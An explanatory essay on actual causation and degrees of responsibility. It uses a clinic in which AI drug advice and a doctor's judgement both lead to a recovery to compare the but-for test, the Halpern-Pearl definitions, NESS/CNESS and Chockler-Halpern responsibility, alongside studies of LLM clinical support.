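# Actual causation, responsibility and Shapley value: dividing credit for an outcome between AI advice and its other causes

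## What it means to give advice a share of an outcome

Causal attribution means tracing a particular outcome back to the events that produced it. Philosophers, statisticians, courts and designers of learning software do this by different rules, and they often also want to divide the outcome among its causes. Assigning a share to advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is difficult because the advice affects the outcome only through a person, who could have ignored it and might have made the same decision without it.

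An AI system at a small clinic reads a patient's notes and recommends the right drug. The doctor has chosen the same drug on her own, or would have without the recommendation. She prescribes it, the patient completes the course, and a year later he is well. How much of the credit for his recovery belongs to the recommendation?

Four letters are enough to describe the case. A is 1 if the AI recommends the right drug and 0 if it stays silent. D is 1 if the doctor forms her own judgement in favour of that drug. P is 1 if the patient completes whatever course she prescribes, and R is 1 if he is well a year later. One equation connects them:

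R = P and (A or D)

The patient recovers if he completes the course and the AI, the doctor or both picked the right drug. Two histories fit this equation.

- **Two-opinions history.** The doctor examines the patient and settles on the drug. Only then does she open the recommendation, and it names the same drug. D is 1 whatever the AI does. Philosophers call this overdetermination: two causes are present, and each was enough without the other.
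- **Advice-first history.** The doctor opens the recommendation before she has thought about treatment, accepts it, and never forms a judgement. Had the AI been silent, she would have worked the case out and chosen the same drug. Here D has an equation of its own, D = not A, and its actual value is 0. This is preemption: one cause brings about the outcome and so cuts off a backup that would otherwise have done so.

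The patient's file may look the same in both histories, with one recommendation, one matching prescription and one recovery. Telling them apart takes a record of what the clinician thought before the advice arrived. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports such a record from two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers there wrote a full care plan, submitted it to a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and then revised it if they wished. Across 660 patient visits, they changed their prescribing in 54% of the notes and their diagnosis in 41%. The study compares only decisions, however. For ethical reasons, a physician who worked independently of both plans treated every patient, so no recovery depended on the advice. Those physicians also saw little or no improvement in the revised plans, which is a reason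 not to count a changed decision as a contribution to a better outcome.

### Running the but-for test

The letters and equations together form a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from other variables and background conditions. The background conditions are set outside the model, and include the patient's illness, the doctor's training and the patient's habit of finishing his pills. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, makes the equations deterministic and puts all the uncertainty into the background conditions. Under this approach, a drug that works for nine patients in ten is certain to work for some patients and certain to fail for the others, and the doctor does not know which kind of patient she is treating.

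The equations run in only one direction. Recovery depends on taking the pills, but if the patient recovered some other way, that would not cause him to have taken them. The direction matters when someone intervenes, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of its own equation. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, describes replacing the variable's equation with the new value and recalculating everything downstream of it, while leaving everything upstream unchanged.

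Interventions let us define counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in this case had something been different and the background conditions stayed the same. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps for working one out, usually called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background conditions from what actually happened. The clinic's patient recovered, and in the model only the drug can lead to recovery, so the drug must suit him. Action is the intervention, for example setting A to 0. Prediction then runs the equations again with the inferred background conditions.

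The but-for test, which the common law uses, is the simplest rule that one can build from these parts. An event is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Applied to the clinic, it gives these results:

| Change made in the model | Two-opinions history: is the patient well? | Advice-first history: is the patient well? |
|---|---|---|
| AI silent (A = 0) | Yes, the doctor had already chosen the drug | Yes, the doctor now works it out herself |
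| No judgement by the doctor (D = 0) | Yes, she follows the advice | Yes, she had formed none anyway |
| Patient abandons the course (P = 0) | No | No |
| A and D both set to 0 | No | No |

The but-for test gives the advice no credit in either history and counts the patient's adherence as a cause in both. In the two-opinions history it gives the doctor's judgement no credit either, which leaves the patient as the only cause of his own recovery, although he could not have taken a drug that nobody had chosen. As the last row shows, recovery depends on the advice and the judgement taken together, but the test checks them one at a time. According to Hitchcock, the but-for definition was known to be inadequate by 1925. Later formal definitions of actual cause try to repair it by holding other variables at chosen values during the test.

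The result also depends on what the AI would have done if it had not given this advice. The table assumes it would have said nothing. Suppose instead that it would have recommended a useless drug, and that the doctor in the advice-first history, who was not thinking the case through, would have prescribed it. Then the recovery depends on the AI's actual recommendation, which is a cause under the but-for test. In the two-opinions history, the doctor had already made up her mind, so the advice still gets no credit if she would have kept to her choice.

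Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, find the same ambiguity in a case about a medicine. A woman they call Juanita took 80 mg of the cholesterol drug Lipitor every day for three years and developed diabetes. One can ask whether she would have avoided diabetes if she had taken no Lipitor, taken 40 mg a day, or stopped after two years, and each question compares what happened with a different hypothetical case. Halpern accepts that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another, and thinks the choice of model is the right thing to argue about. For the clinic, part of that argument is about what the software would have displayed instead, which is a factual question, and part is a choice about which comparison matters.

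### The average effect of advice and the cause of one recovery

Whether AI advice helps patients in general is a separate question from whether it helped this patient, and the answers can differ. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the general effect in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without an LLM that checked their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The average effect is therefore uncertain, and probably small if it exists. Bilal Mateen, a co-author,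 said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Vyonne Njeri, one of the clinical officers, had no such doubt about one child, a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She told NPR that she thought he had a cold, but an alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Without the alert, she said, the child "would have just gone home". That is a but-for claim about one infant. In the clinic's letters, D was 0 and would have stayed at 0. The trial can neither confirm nor refute the claim, because a tool with no average benefit may still have been decisive for this boy. The claim rests on Njeri's own estimate of what she was about to do. Her estimate is fairly good evidence about whether he would have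 been referred, but much weaker evidence about how his health will turn out.

A larger trial would estimate the average effect more precisely, but it would not determine the advice's effect in a single case like this one. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) explains why using potential outcomes. Each person has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, and the individual effect is the difference between the two, but nobody ever sees both. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients recover with AI advice and 60 of 100 similar patients recover without it. The advice could have rescued 20 patients and harmed none, or rescued 40 and harmed 20, with the same totals.

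Dawid and Musio call the two problems "effects of causes" and "causes of effects". Courts have had to separate them too. In the Lipitor litigation, more than three thousand women sued the manufacturer, Pfizer, and had to show first that the drug can cause diabetes and then that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the first point only for the 80 mg dose, and it found the second unproven in the two cases selected for closer attention. Dawid and Musio point out that the second kind of question is odd. Before Juanita starts the drug, we don't know whether she will develop diabetes. Once she has taken it and developed diabetes, we are uncertain only about whether the drug caused it. Group data can usually narrow the answer to a range but not determine it exactly. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) cites John Stuart Mill's 1843 warning that the causes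 of effects are much harder to study than the effects of causes.

A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know its average effect, which a trial can estimate. But even a favourable trial does not show what caused a particular patient's recovery, so it is not enough to credit the software with that recovery.

### Five questions about one outcome

Even for a single patient, asking for the advice's share of the outcome can mean asking what caused it, how responsible each party is, who is to blame, who should pay, or what a learning system should reinforce. The answers to these questions can differ without any of them being wrong.

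An event either is or isn't a cause of an outcome, but its responsibility for that outcome comes in degrees. Halpern measures responsibility by how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. In the two-opinions history one change is enough, because without the doctor's judgement the recovery would depend on the advice.

Blame depends partly on what people knew. Halpern imagines a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor may be fully responsible for the death in the sense just given, but if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, he is perhaps not to blame. In legal arguments, what he should have known may matter more than what he did know. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) go further in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They study systems in which the AI decides alone when it is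 confident and otherwise flags the case for a human. If the AI fails to flag a case and makes an error that a human working alone would also have made, their rule still assigns responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the flagging, even though a flag would have changed nothing. They justify this by the standard that an AI ought to meet. The rule is a reasonable way to set duties, but it can't also measure how much each party contributed to the outcome.

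People also mix cause and blame in their everyday judgements. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI both intended a harm, participants attributed more causal responsibility to the human than to the AI, even when the human was further back in the causal chain. Survey answers about what caused an outcome may therefore partly reflect people's views on who behaved badly.

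A party's share of the fault can differ from its share of the payment. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, and 36% put some of the fault on the AI system itself. Under current American law, such a system cannot be a defendant or pay anyone, so the researchers told the jurors to divide the fault for the same accident again without it. In 27% to 73% of the affected verdicts, depending on how one counts, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or to the person using the AI.

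The amount a court orders someone to pay is a poor guide to how much they contributed, because the same division of fault can lead to very different payments under different rules. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault. Under comparative negligence, which deducts the victim's portion, the victim may recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which bars recovery by any victim who is at all at fault, the victim recovers nothing. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from a defendant who was 1% at fault, for instance because the defendant with the other 98% has much less money.

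The question of what to reinforce belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the credit assignment problem as working out, from limited experience, how much an action influences a later outcome. The purpose is to act better next time. If the clinic's AI earned a reward for every patient who was well after a year, it would be rewarded for recoveries that a competent doctor would have produced anyway, and it might learn that any recommendation works well in her clinic. If it earned nothing whenever the doctor would have managed alone, its training would not reinforce recommending the right drug in such cases, and the next patient's doctor may need the help. The program needs to learn the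 effect of recommending this drug across the kinds of patient and doctor it will encounter, which is closer to an average effect than to the cause of one recovery.

### What a year's delay adds

The Kenyan trial counted failures within 14 days, whereas the clinic's patient is judged to be well a year later. In that year he may see other doctors, take other drugs or change how he lives. Each of these is another candidate cause and changes how close the original advice was to being decisive. Anyone assigning blame must work out what the doctor could have known on the day, while already knowing the outcome. A court may have more parties to divide damages among. A learning system gets one late reward for all the decisions made along the way, and Pignatelli and colleagues note that such conditions make it hard to tell lucky outcomes from those produced by informed decisions.

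The unobserved alternative also drifts further from the record. Aalaila and colleagues tried to estimate such alternatives in simulations where they knew the true path. In the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic behaviour, they shifted the starting point by one ten-thousandth and estimated the path that would have followed. With every parameter known exactly, the estimates left the true path at around step 500. With slightly wrong parameters they left it at around step 300, and with parameters drawn from their whole range of uncertainty, at around step 10. The same methods reconstructed the actual path quite accurately, so a good record of what happened does not guarantee a good estimate of what would have happened. But in a model of logistic growth, which settles at a stable level, the estimated alternatives stayed close to the true one. An infection that clears for good may behave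 more like the growth model than a relapsing illness would.

Someone also has to decide what stays the same in the alternative world, and over long periods that decision can determine the answer. Dawid and Musio describe lawsuits in which American states claimed health costs from tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had disclosed the dangers early, people would have quit and lived longer, and their care might well have cost the states more. The claim seems to require a world in which people were healthier but lived exactly as long as they did, even though the companies' actions also affected how long they lived. Dawid and Musio call such choices "a matter of imagination rather than science". The same difficulty arises in the clinic if we suppose that neither the AI nor the doctor had picked the right drug in January. The patient goes without it all year if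 his later visits stay as they were, but another doctor may prescribe it in March if he is free to come back because he is still ill.

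## Two stones and a broken window: deciding what caused an outcome

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone accurately at a window. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks the glass, and Billy's passes through the empty frame a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy's throw broke the window and Billy's did not. But Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because Billy's stone would have broken the window if she hadn't thrown hers. Billy's throw fails too, so by this test neither throw caused the window to break.

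Philosophers and computer scientists use this story, usually with a bottle instead of a window, to test definitions of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular outcome on a particular occasion. It is a case of preemption, like the clinic's advice-first history.

The simplest model has three variables, each 1 or 0: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and WB (the window breaks), with WB = ST or BT. Suzy and Billy are interchangeable in this model, so no definition can tell them apart. The same equation would also fit a case of overdetermination, in which both stones hit at the same instant. To represent the order of arrival, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl add two variables, SH (Suzy's stone hits) and BH (Billy's stone hits the intact window):

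SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

WB = SH or BH

In the actual case every variable is 1 except BH. Halpern concludes from the repair that anyone who claims one event preempted another needs a variable whose value would have been different if the other event had been the real cause. Lawyers use such a variable when they show that a bullet entered from the left and so came from one gunman's position and not the other's. In the clinic example, this variable is D, which stands for the doctor's own judgement.

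### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. All three versions keep the but-for test but let one run it under a contingency, which means holding some other variables at chosen values during the test. The 2015 version is the easiest to state. An event X = x, which may be a combination of several events, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

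- **AC1.** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables such that, if they keep their actual values w* and X takes some different value x′, the outcome does not happen. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ, where the arrows stand for interventions and ¬ means "not".
- **AC3.** No smaller part of the combination meets AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. The set W can be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

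Suzy's throw is a cause because if we set ST to 0 and hold BH at its actual value of 0, neither stone hits and the window survives. Billy's throw is not a cause because if we set BT to 0, Suzy's stone still hits and the window still breaks, whatever else we hold at its actual value.

The contingency that makes Suzy's throw a cause is peculiar because Billy throws accurately at an intact window, yet his stone doesn't hit it. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) concede that holding variables fixed in this way looks ad hoc at first, but they defend it with an example about lending. Suppose a person's gender affects a loan decision through salary, which the lender may consider, and through a prejudice about reliability, which it may not. To isolate the effect through salary, we vary gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value. Holding BH at 0 isolates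 the effect through Suzy's stone in the same way. This gives the method a clear meaning, but someone asking who deserves credit may care about more than one route.

The older versions allow more contingencies and need a further check to compensate:

| Version | Values at which one may hold the variables in W | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any values | With X at its actual value and W at the chosen values, the outcome still happens, even if any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values |
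| Updated (2005) | Any values | The same, and the outcome also happens if only some of the variables in W take their chosen values |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | None |

To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, the older versions can use a more natural contingency, in which Billy never throws. Allowing such contingencies could also make Billy's throw a cause, in a contingency where Suzy never throws, but the further check rules this out. If Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and BH is set back to its actual value of 0, the window doesn't break, so Billy's throw fails the check.

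A counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl prompted the 2005 update. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man fires a different gun. The first man loads, the second does not fire, and the third does. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death, because we may suppose that the second man fires and the third doesn't. The 2005 version also checks the case where the third man doesn't fire and the second man's behavior stays as it was, so that nobody fires. The prisoner then lives even though the gun is loaded, so loading it is not a cause. It is not a cause under the 2015 version either, because we may not suppose that the second man fired.

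Halpern proves that anything that is a cause, or part of a joint cause, under the 2015 version is also a cause under both older ones. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right, and thinks the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

### The clinic's two histories

The clinic's equation is R = P and (A or D), and in the two-opinions history all four variables are 1. The but-for test has already shown that the patient recovers without the advice or without the doctor's judgement, but not if both are missing. Holding other variables at their actual values does not change this. Under the modified version, the advice and the judgement are therefore jointly a cause, but neither is a cause alone. Halpern calls each "part of a cause", and thinks what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. Under the original version, we may suppose that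 the doctor formed no judgement. The recovery then depends on the advice, so the advice is a cause by itself. The updated version gives the same answer.

In the advice-first history, D = not A, and the modified version allows us to hold D at 0 because that is its actual value. If we also set A to 0, nobody has picked the drug and the patient does not recover, so the advice alone is a cause.

So the advice has a stronger claim to be a cause in the advice-first history, although the patient would have recovered without it in both histories. This is because the definition depends on how the recovery came about, and in the advice-first history it came about only through the advice. The model has no variable for the doctor's prescribing, but if we add one, the prescription is a but-for cause in both histories, alongside the patient's adherence. An outcome can have any number of actual causes,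 and the definition does not divide the credit among them. Degrees of responsibility measure how close each cause came to being decisive.

### Causes of causes

Actual causation is not always transitive, so A can cause B, and B can cause C, without A causing C. Even if every link between a piece of advice and a distant outcome is causal, the advice may not have caused the outcome.

Halpern shows this with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boy is in hospital with a serious but nonfatal disease. One dose of medicine will cure him, but two would kill him. Monday's doctor gives him a dose, so Tuesday's doctor, who would otherwise have treated him, gives him nothing. The boy is alive on Wednesday.

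1. Monday's dose caused Tuesday's doctor to give none.
2. The absence of a dose on Tuesday caused the boy to be alive on Wednesday, since a second dose would have killed him.
3. Monday's dose did not cause the boy to be alive on Wednesday. Without it he would have had one harmless dose on Tuesday. Even if one holds Tuesday's dose at "none", he survives, because the disease is not fatal.

Halpern uses the 2005 version for this example, and the modified version gives the same results. The answer also depends on how we describe the outcome. For example, Monday's dose did cause the boy to be well by Tuesday morning.

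AI advice could produce the same pattern. Suppose a specialist in March withholds a second drug because it would be dangerous in combination with the one the AI recommended in January. The advice caused the specialist to withhold the second drug, and withholding it kept the patient safe. But the advice did not keep the patient safe, because there would have been no danger without the drug it recommended. An auditor who confirmed each link could credit the software with averting a danger that its own recommendation had created.

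The safer method is to test the first event directly against the final outcome, in a model that includes the events in between. This becomes laborious over a long series of events, because each extra variable doubles the number of sets that one might hold fixed, and twenty variables give about a million sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified version is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the modified version with two lists drawn up in advance, one of variables that may be causes and one of variables that the analyst may hold fixed.

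### The choice of variables

Describing the same events with different variables can change the verdict. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If the model has one variable for which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival. If it has two, "went left" and "went right", flipping the switch is a cause under all three versions of the definition, because with "went left" held at its actual value of 0, the train would never arrive if the switch were left unflipped. Similarly, when an AI steers a doctor from one good drug to another equally good one, whether its advice is a cause of the patient's recovery can depend on the choice of variables.

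The two-opinions history is just as sensitive. Halpern shows how this happens with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start, and his construction carries over to the clinic. One adds variables for how the drug came to be chosen: "advice only" (A and not D), "judgement only" (D and not A) and "both" (A and D). The patient recovers if he completes the course and any one of the three is 1. In fact "both" is 1 and the other two are 0. Now hold "judgement only" at 0 and remove the advice. All three are then 0, the patient does not recover, and the advice is a cause by itself. Adding just one of the variables has a stranger effect:

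| Variables added to the two-opinions model | The advice (modified version) | The doctor's judgement (modified version) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause |
| "Advice only", "judgement only" and "both" | A cause | A cause |
| "Judgement only" | A cause | Not a cause |
| "Advice only" | Not a cause | A cause |

Halpern regards this as a strength. If a model includes variables for the mechanism, its maker presumably cares about the mechanism, and without the lightning the fire would have started by a different mechanism. That is a good defence for the window, where a camera could show whose stone hit, but a much weaker one for the clinic, where the added variables contain only information already in A and D. A vendor could give the software sole credit, and a doctor could claim it for herself, by writing down the same facts in different ways.

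Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values the variables are allowed to take. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older versions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if its only options were 100 and nothing. Halpern says that the law would typically count the smaller polluter as a cause, and that he is not sure what the right answer is.

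Even after people agree on the variables, they still have to find the equations and background conditions. *From Type to Token* (2026) points out that the Halpern-Pearl definition takes all of these as given. It defines what a cause is, given the right model of an individual case, but it doesn't help estimate that model from population data. Where individuals differ enormously, refining the definition does not help solve the estimation problem. In the clinic's case, the definition can distinguish between the two histories but cannot help anyone find out which one happened.

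### Bogus prevention and what is normal

An assassin plans to put lethal poison in his victim's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison to neutralise. The original and updated versions count it as a cause, because they allow us to suppose that the assassin did use the poison. Under the modified version, the antidote alone is not a cause, but the antidote and the absence of poison together are. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, since changing both would have killed the victim, though he accepts that intuitions may differ.

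In this example, the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. The same equation describes the forest fire, which starts if there is lightning or a match, and the same "or" connects the AI and the doctor in the two-opinions history. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values has to treat these cases alike. Yet most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire but would not call the antidote a cause of the survival.

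Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore add a ranking of how normal different situations are. An event is a cause only if the contingency that reveals the outcome's dependence on it is at least as normal as what actually happened. On their assumptions about what is typical, a world where someone poisons the coffee and nobody adds an antidote does not meet this condition, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. The ranking also helps with omissions. If a hospital has 100 doctors and none of them treats a patient, each of them could have cured him. But doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. Halpern also uses normality to handle a harder variant of the bodyguard story, in which the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote.

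Halpern acknowledges that this gives the modeller a great deal of freedom. A modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual events as more normal than every contingency that would support it. He replies that psychologists have identified what people treat as normal, including what is frequent, what is morally right and what follows convention, and that the law often supplies its own standards, such as the required strength of a seat belt. These norms constrain the ranking, but they also bring moral judgements into the question of what caused an outcome. Anyone who tries to establish the cause before deciding about blame will therefore already have made some of the judgement about blame.

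Requiring contingencies to be normal could also undo the result for the advice-first history. The advice was a cause there because of a contingency in which the AI is silent and the doctor still forms no judgement, but a doctor who gets no recommendation would normally think about treatment. The updated version can avoid this problem if the model includes a variable for whether the doctor is able to work out the right drug. We can then suppose a doctor who is unable to, which is normal enough, and the recovery depends on the advice. The modified version does not allow this, because the actual doctor was able to work out the right drug.

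### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The main rival to the Halpern-Pearl definition comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, who built on work by Hart and Honoré. Under his NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. The clinic's advice passes this test in both histories, because the advice and the patient's adherence are together enough for recovery whatever the doctor thinks, and adherence alone is not. In the two-opinions history, the doctor's judgement passes in the same way. The advice and the judgement are therefore two separate causes under NESS, whereas under the modified Halpern-Pearl version they are one joint cause.

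Halpern objects that Wright never properly defines "enough". Suppose Pamela drinks poisoned tea and someone shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make the poisoning a cause. Wright answers that they are sufficient only if she is also alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, since someone who drinks the tea ends up dead whether or not the condition holds.

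*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) fills the gap with structural equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for a variable's value if the variable's equation gives that value whatever values the other variables take. An event is a direct cause if it is a necessary element of such a set, and it is a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the outcome. Billy's throw does not start such a chain, because his stone never hits the intact window.

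Allowing chains creates a new problem. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy's stone breaks the window. Because she did not throw, her stone did not hit, which left the window intact for Billy's stone to hit and break. Each step is a direct cause of the next, so Suzy's not throwing counts as a cause of the breakage. Similarly, if the clinic's AI had been silent and the doctor had worked out the treatment herself, the silence would be a NESS cause of the recovery. Beckers finds such results unacceptable.

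His Counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS) adds a condition about paths. The event must be a NESS cause along some path of variables, and there must be an alternative to the event that would not cause the same outcome along that path or any part of it. The AI's silence leads to recovery through D, but it fails this condition because speaking up would have led to recovery directly, using nothing outside that path. In the advice-first history, the advice meets this condition because it acts directly and silence could have led to recovery only through D. The advice also meets it in the two-opinions history, so under CNESS it is a cause in both.

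*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) argues for CNESS with two examples on which it disagrees with the modified Halpern-Pearl version. The first adds to the story of the prisoner that the third man fires only if the second does not. The first man loads the gun, the second does not fire it, and the third shoots the prisoner. Under the modified version, loading the gun is now part of a cause. If the gun had been empty and the second man had fired it, the third man would have held back and the prisoner would have lived, and neither change alone would have saved him. Beckers thinks that loading a gun that nobody fired cannot become a cause just because the third man was watching the second. Under CNESS, loading the gun is not a cause, because it could have contributed to the death only if the second man had fired.

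The same equations can describe a case in the clinic. The AI recommends the right drug, but the doctor never opens the recommendation, so she works out the treatment herself. Under the modified version, the unread recommendation and her failure to open it are jointly a cause of the recovery. Under CNESS, the recommendation is not a cause at all, which seems the better answer.

The second example comes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader shoots a victim, and an obedient member shoots at the same moment on the leader's orders. Either bullet would have been fatal. Under the modified version, only the leader's act is a cause, because without it neither would have fired, whereas the victim would still have died without the member's shot. Under CNESS, both acts are causes. A doctor would be in the member's position if her clinic's software sent its order straight to the pharmacy and she signed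 a duplicate of whatever it proposed. If the drug did harm, the modified version would count the software's order as a cause but not hers. Adding route variables like those in the table above would make her order a cause as well, but the verdict would then depend on the choice of variables again.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Disputes like these usually pit one person's intuition about an example against another's. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts instead from the purpose of statements about actual causes, which he thinks is to help people communicate and learn causal models. Someone unsure that a model is right in every detail should also consider simpler versions of it. On his account, an event is an actual cause if, in one of these simpler models, the outcome might have been different without it.

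In the window example, the simplification removes the link between Billy's hit and the breakage. The window still breaks if Suzy's stone hits, but if it doesn't, the simplified equation allows the window either to break or to stay intact. Without her throw the window might not have broken, so her throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, removing the link between the doctor's judgement and the recovery makes the advice a cause in the advice-first history. Beckers reports that the verdicts are almost identical to those of his earlier definition, which gives them some support beyond the usual examples.

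Halpern and Pass keep the modified definition but state it without structural equations. A is a cause of B if there is some true statement C such that, had A been false and C still true, B would have been false. This definition works in any framework that can evaluate counterfactuals, and it allows beliefs and either-or statements to be causes, which the earlier versions could not handle. Counting beliefs as causes could be useful for analyzing advice, which works by changing what someone believes.

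*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) covers settings that mix discrete actions with continuous change, such as a patient's condition drifting between appointments. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes two decades in which researchers proposed definitions, found counterexamples and proposed new definitions, and says this process continues. It lists four leading versions of AC2, three from Halpern and Pearl's line of work and one from Beckers.

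In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lesperance (2026) define actual causation for games in which several agents move at once. They prove that their account handles preemption and overdetermination well. They also distinguish causal responsibility, which depends on what an agent's action contributed, from strategic responsibility, which roughly concerns what the agent had the power to bring about or prevent. They prove that causal, strategic and combined responsibility can differ. For example, the clinic's doctor could have prescribed something else in either history, whether or not her own judgement was a cause of the recovery.

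## An election won 11–0 or 6–5: degrees of responsibility and blame

Mr B beats Mr G in an election with eleven voters. If he wins 6–5, any one of his supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides, but if he wins 11–0, none of them could have done so alone. The original Halpern-Pearl definition counts every vote for Mr B as a cause of his victory in both cases, so it can't capture this difference.

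Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, put a number on it. They define the degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. A but-for cause needs no changes, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. An event that is not a cause at all gets 0.

At 6–5, each of the six people who voted for Mr B has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the five who voted for Mr G have 0. At 11–0, a vote for Mr B becomes decisive only if five other voters switch to Mr G, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. At 1001–0, each voter's degree would be 1/501.

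These numbers measure how close each vote came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The numbers are not shares of the victory, since they add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one, rather than 1.

Researchers also use degrees of responsibility to check computer systems. If a system must reach a certain state at least once and does so at three points, each point has a degree of 1/3, and the system still works if any two of them fail. A component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure, so a low degree can be good. For example, a clinic where the doctor and the AI reach the right answer separately is safer than one that depends on only one of them.

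### Degrees for the clinic

In the two-opinions history, one change would make the recovery depend on the advice: the doctor forming no judgement. The advice therefore gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the doctor's judgement gets 1/2 in the same way. The patient's adherence is a but-for cause, so it gets 1, and the total is 2.

In the advice-first history, the recovery depends on the advice if we hold D at its actual value of 0. The advice's degree of responsibility depends on whether holding D fixed counts as a change. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition it doesn't, because the definition counts only variables whose values in the contingency differ from their actual values. So k is 0 and the advice's degree of responsibility is 1.

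One might object that holding D at 0 does change something. If the AI had been silent, the doctor would have worked out the treatment, and holding D at 0 prevents that. If we count this as one change, the advice's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern reach 1/2 in a different way in the story of Suzy and Billy. Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1 if we may suppose that Billy's stone misses an intact bottle. But Billy never misses, so a modeller may rule out that contingency as unreasonable. We then have to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, so Suzy's throw gets 1/2. If we also rule out the case where the doctor gets no advice and still gives no thought to treatment, the advice's degree of responsibility depends on whether the model includes the extra variable for whether she is able to work out the right drug. If it does, we can suppose that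 she is not able to, which is one change, and the advice gets 1/2; otherwise the advice gets 0.

| | Two-opinions history | Advice-first history, held values not counted | Advice-first history, held values counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Doctor's judgement | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient's adherence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1½ |

A degree of 1 reflects that the recovery came about through the advice and not the doctor's judgement. A degree of 1/2 also takes account of the backup. Someone asking what happened may prefer 1, and someone asking how much the clinic needs the software may prefer 1/2.

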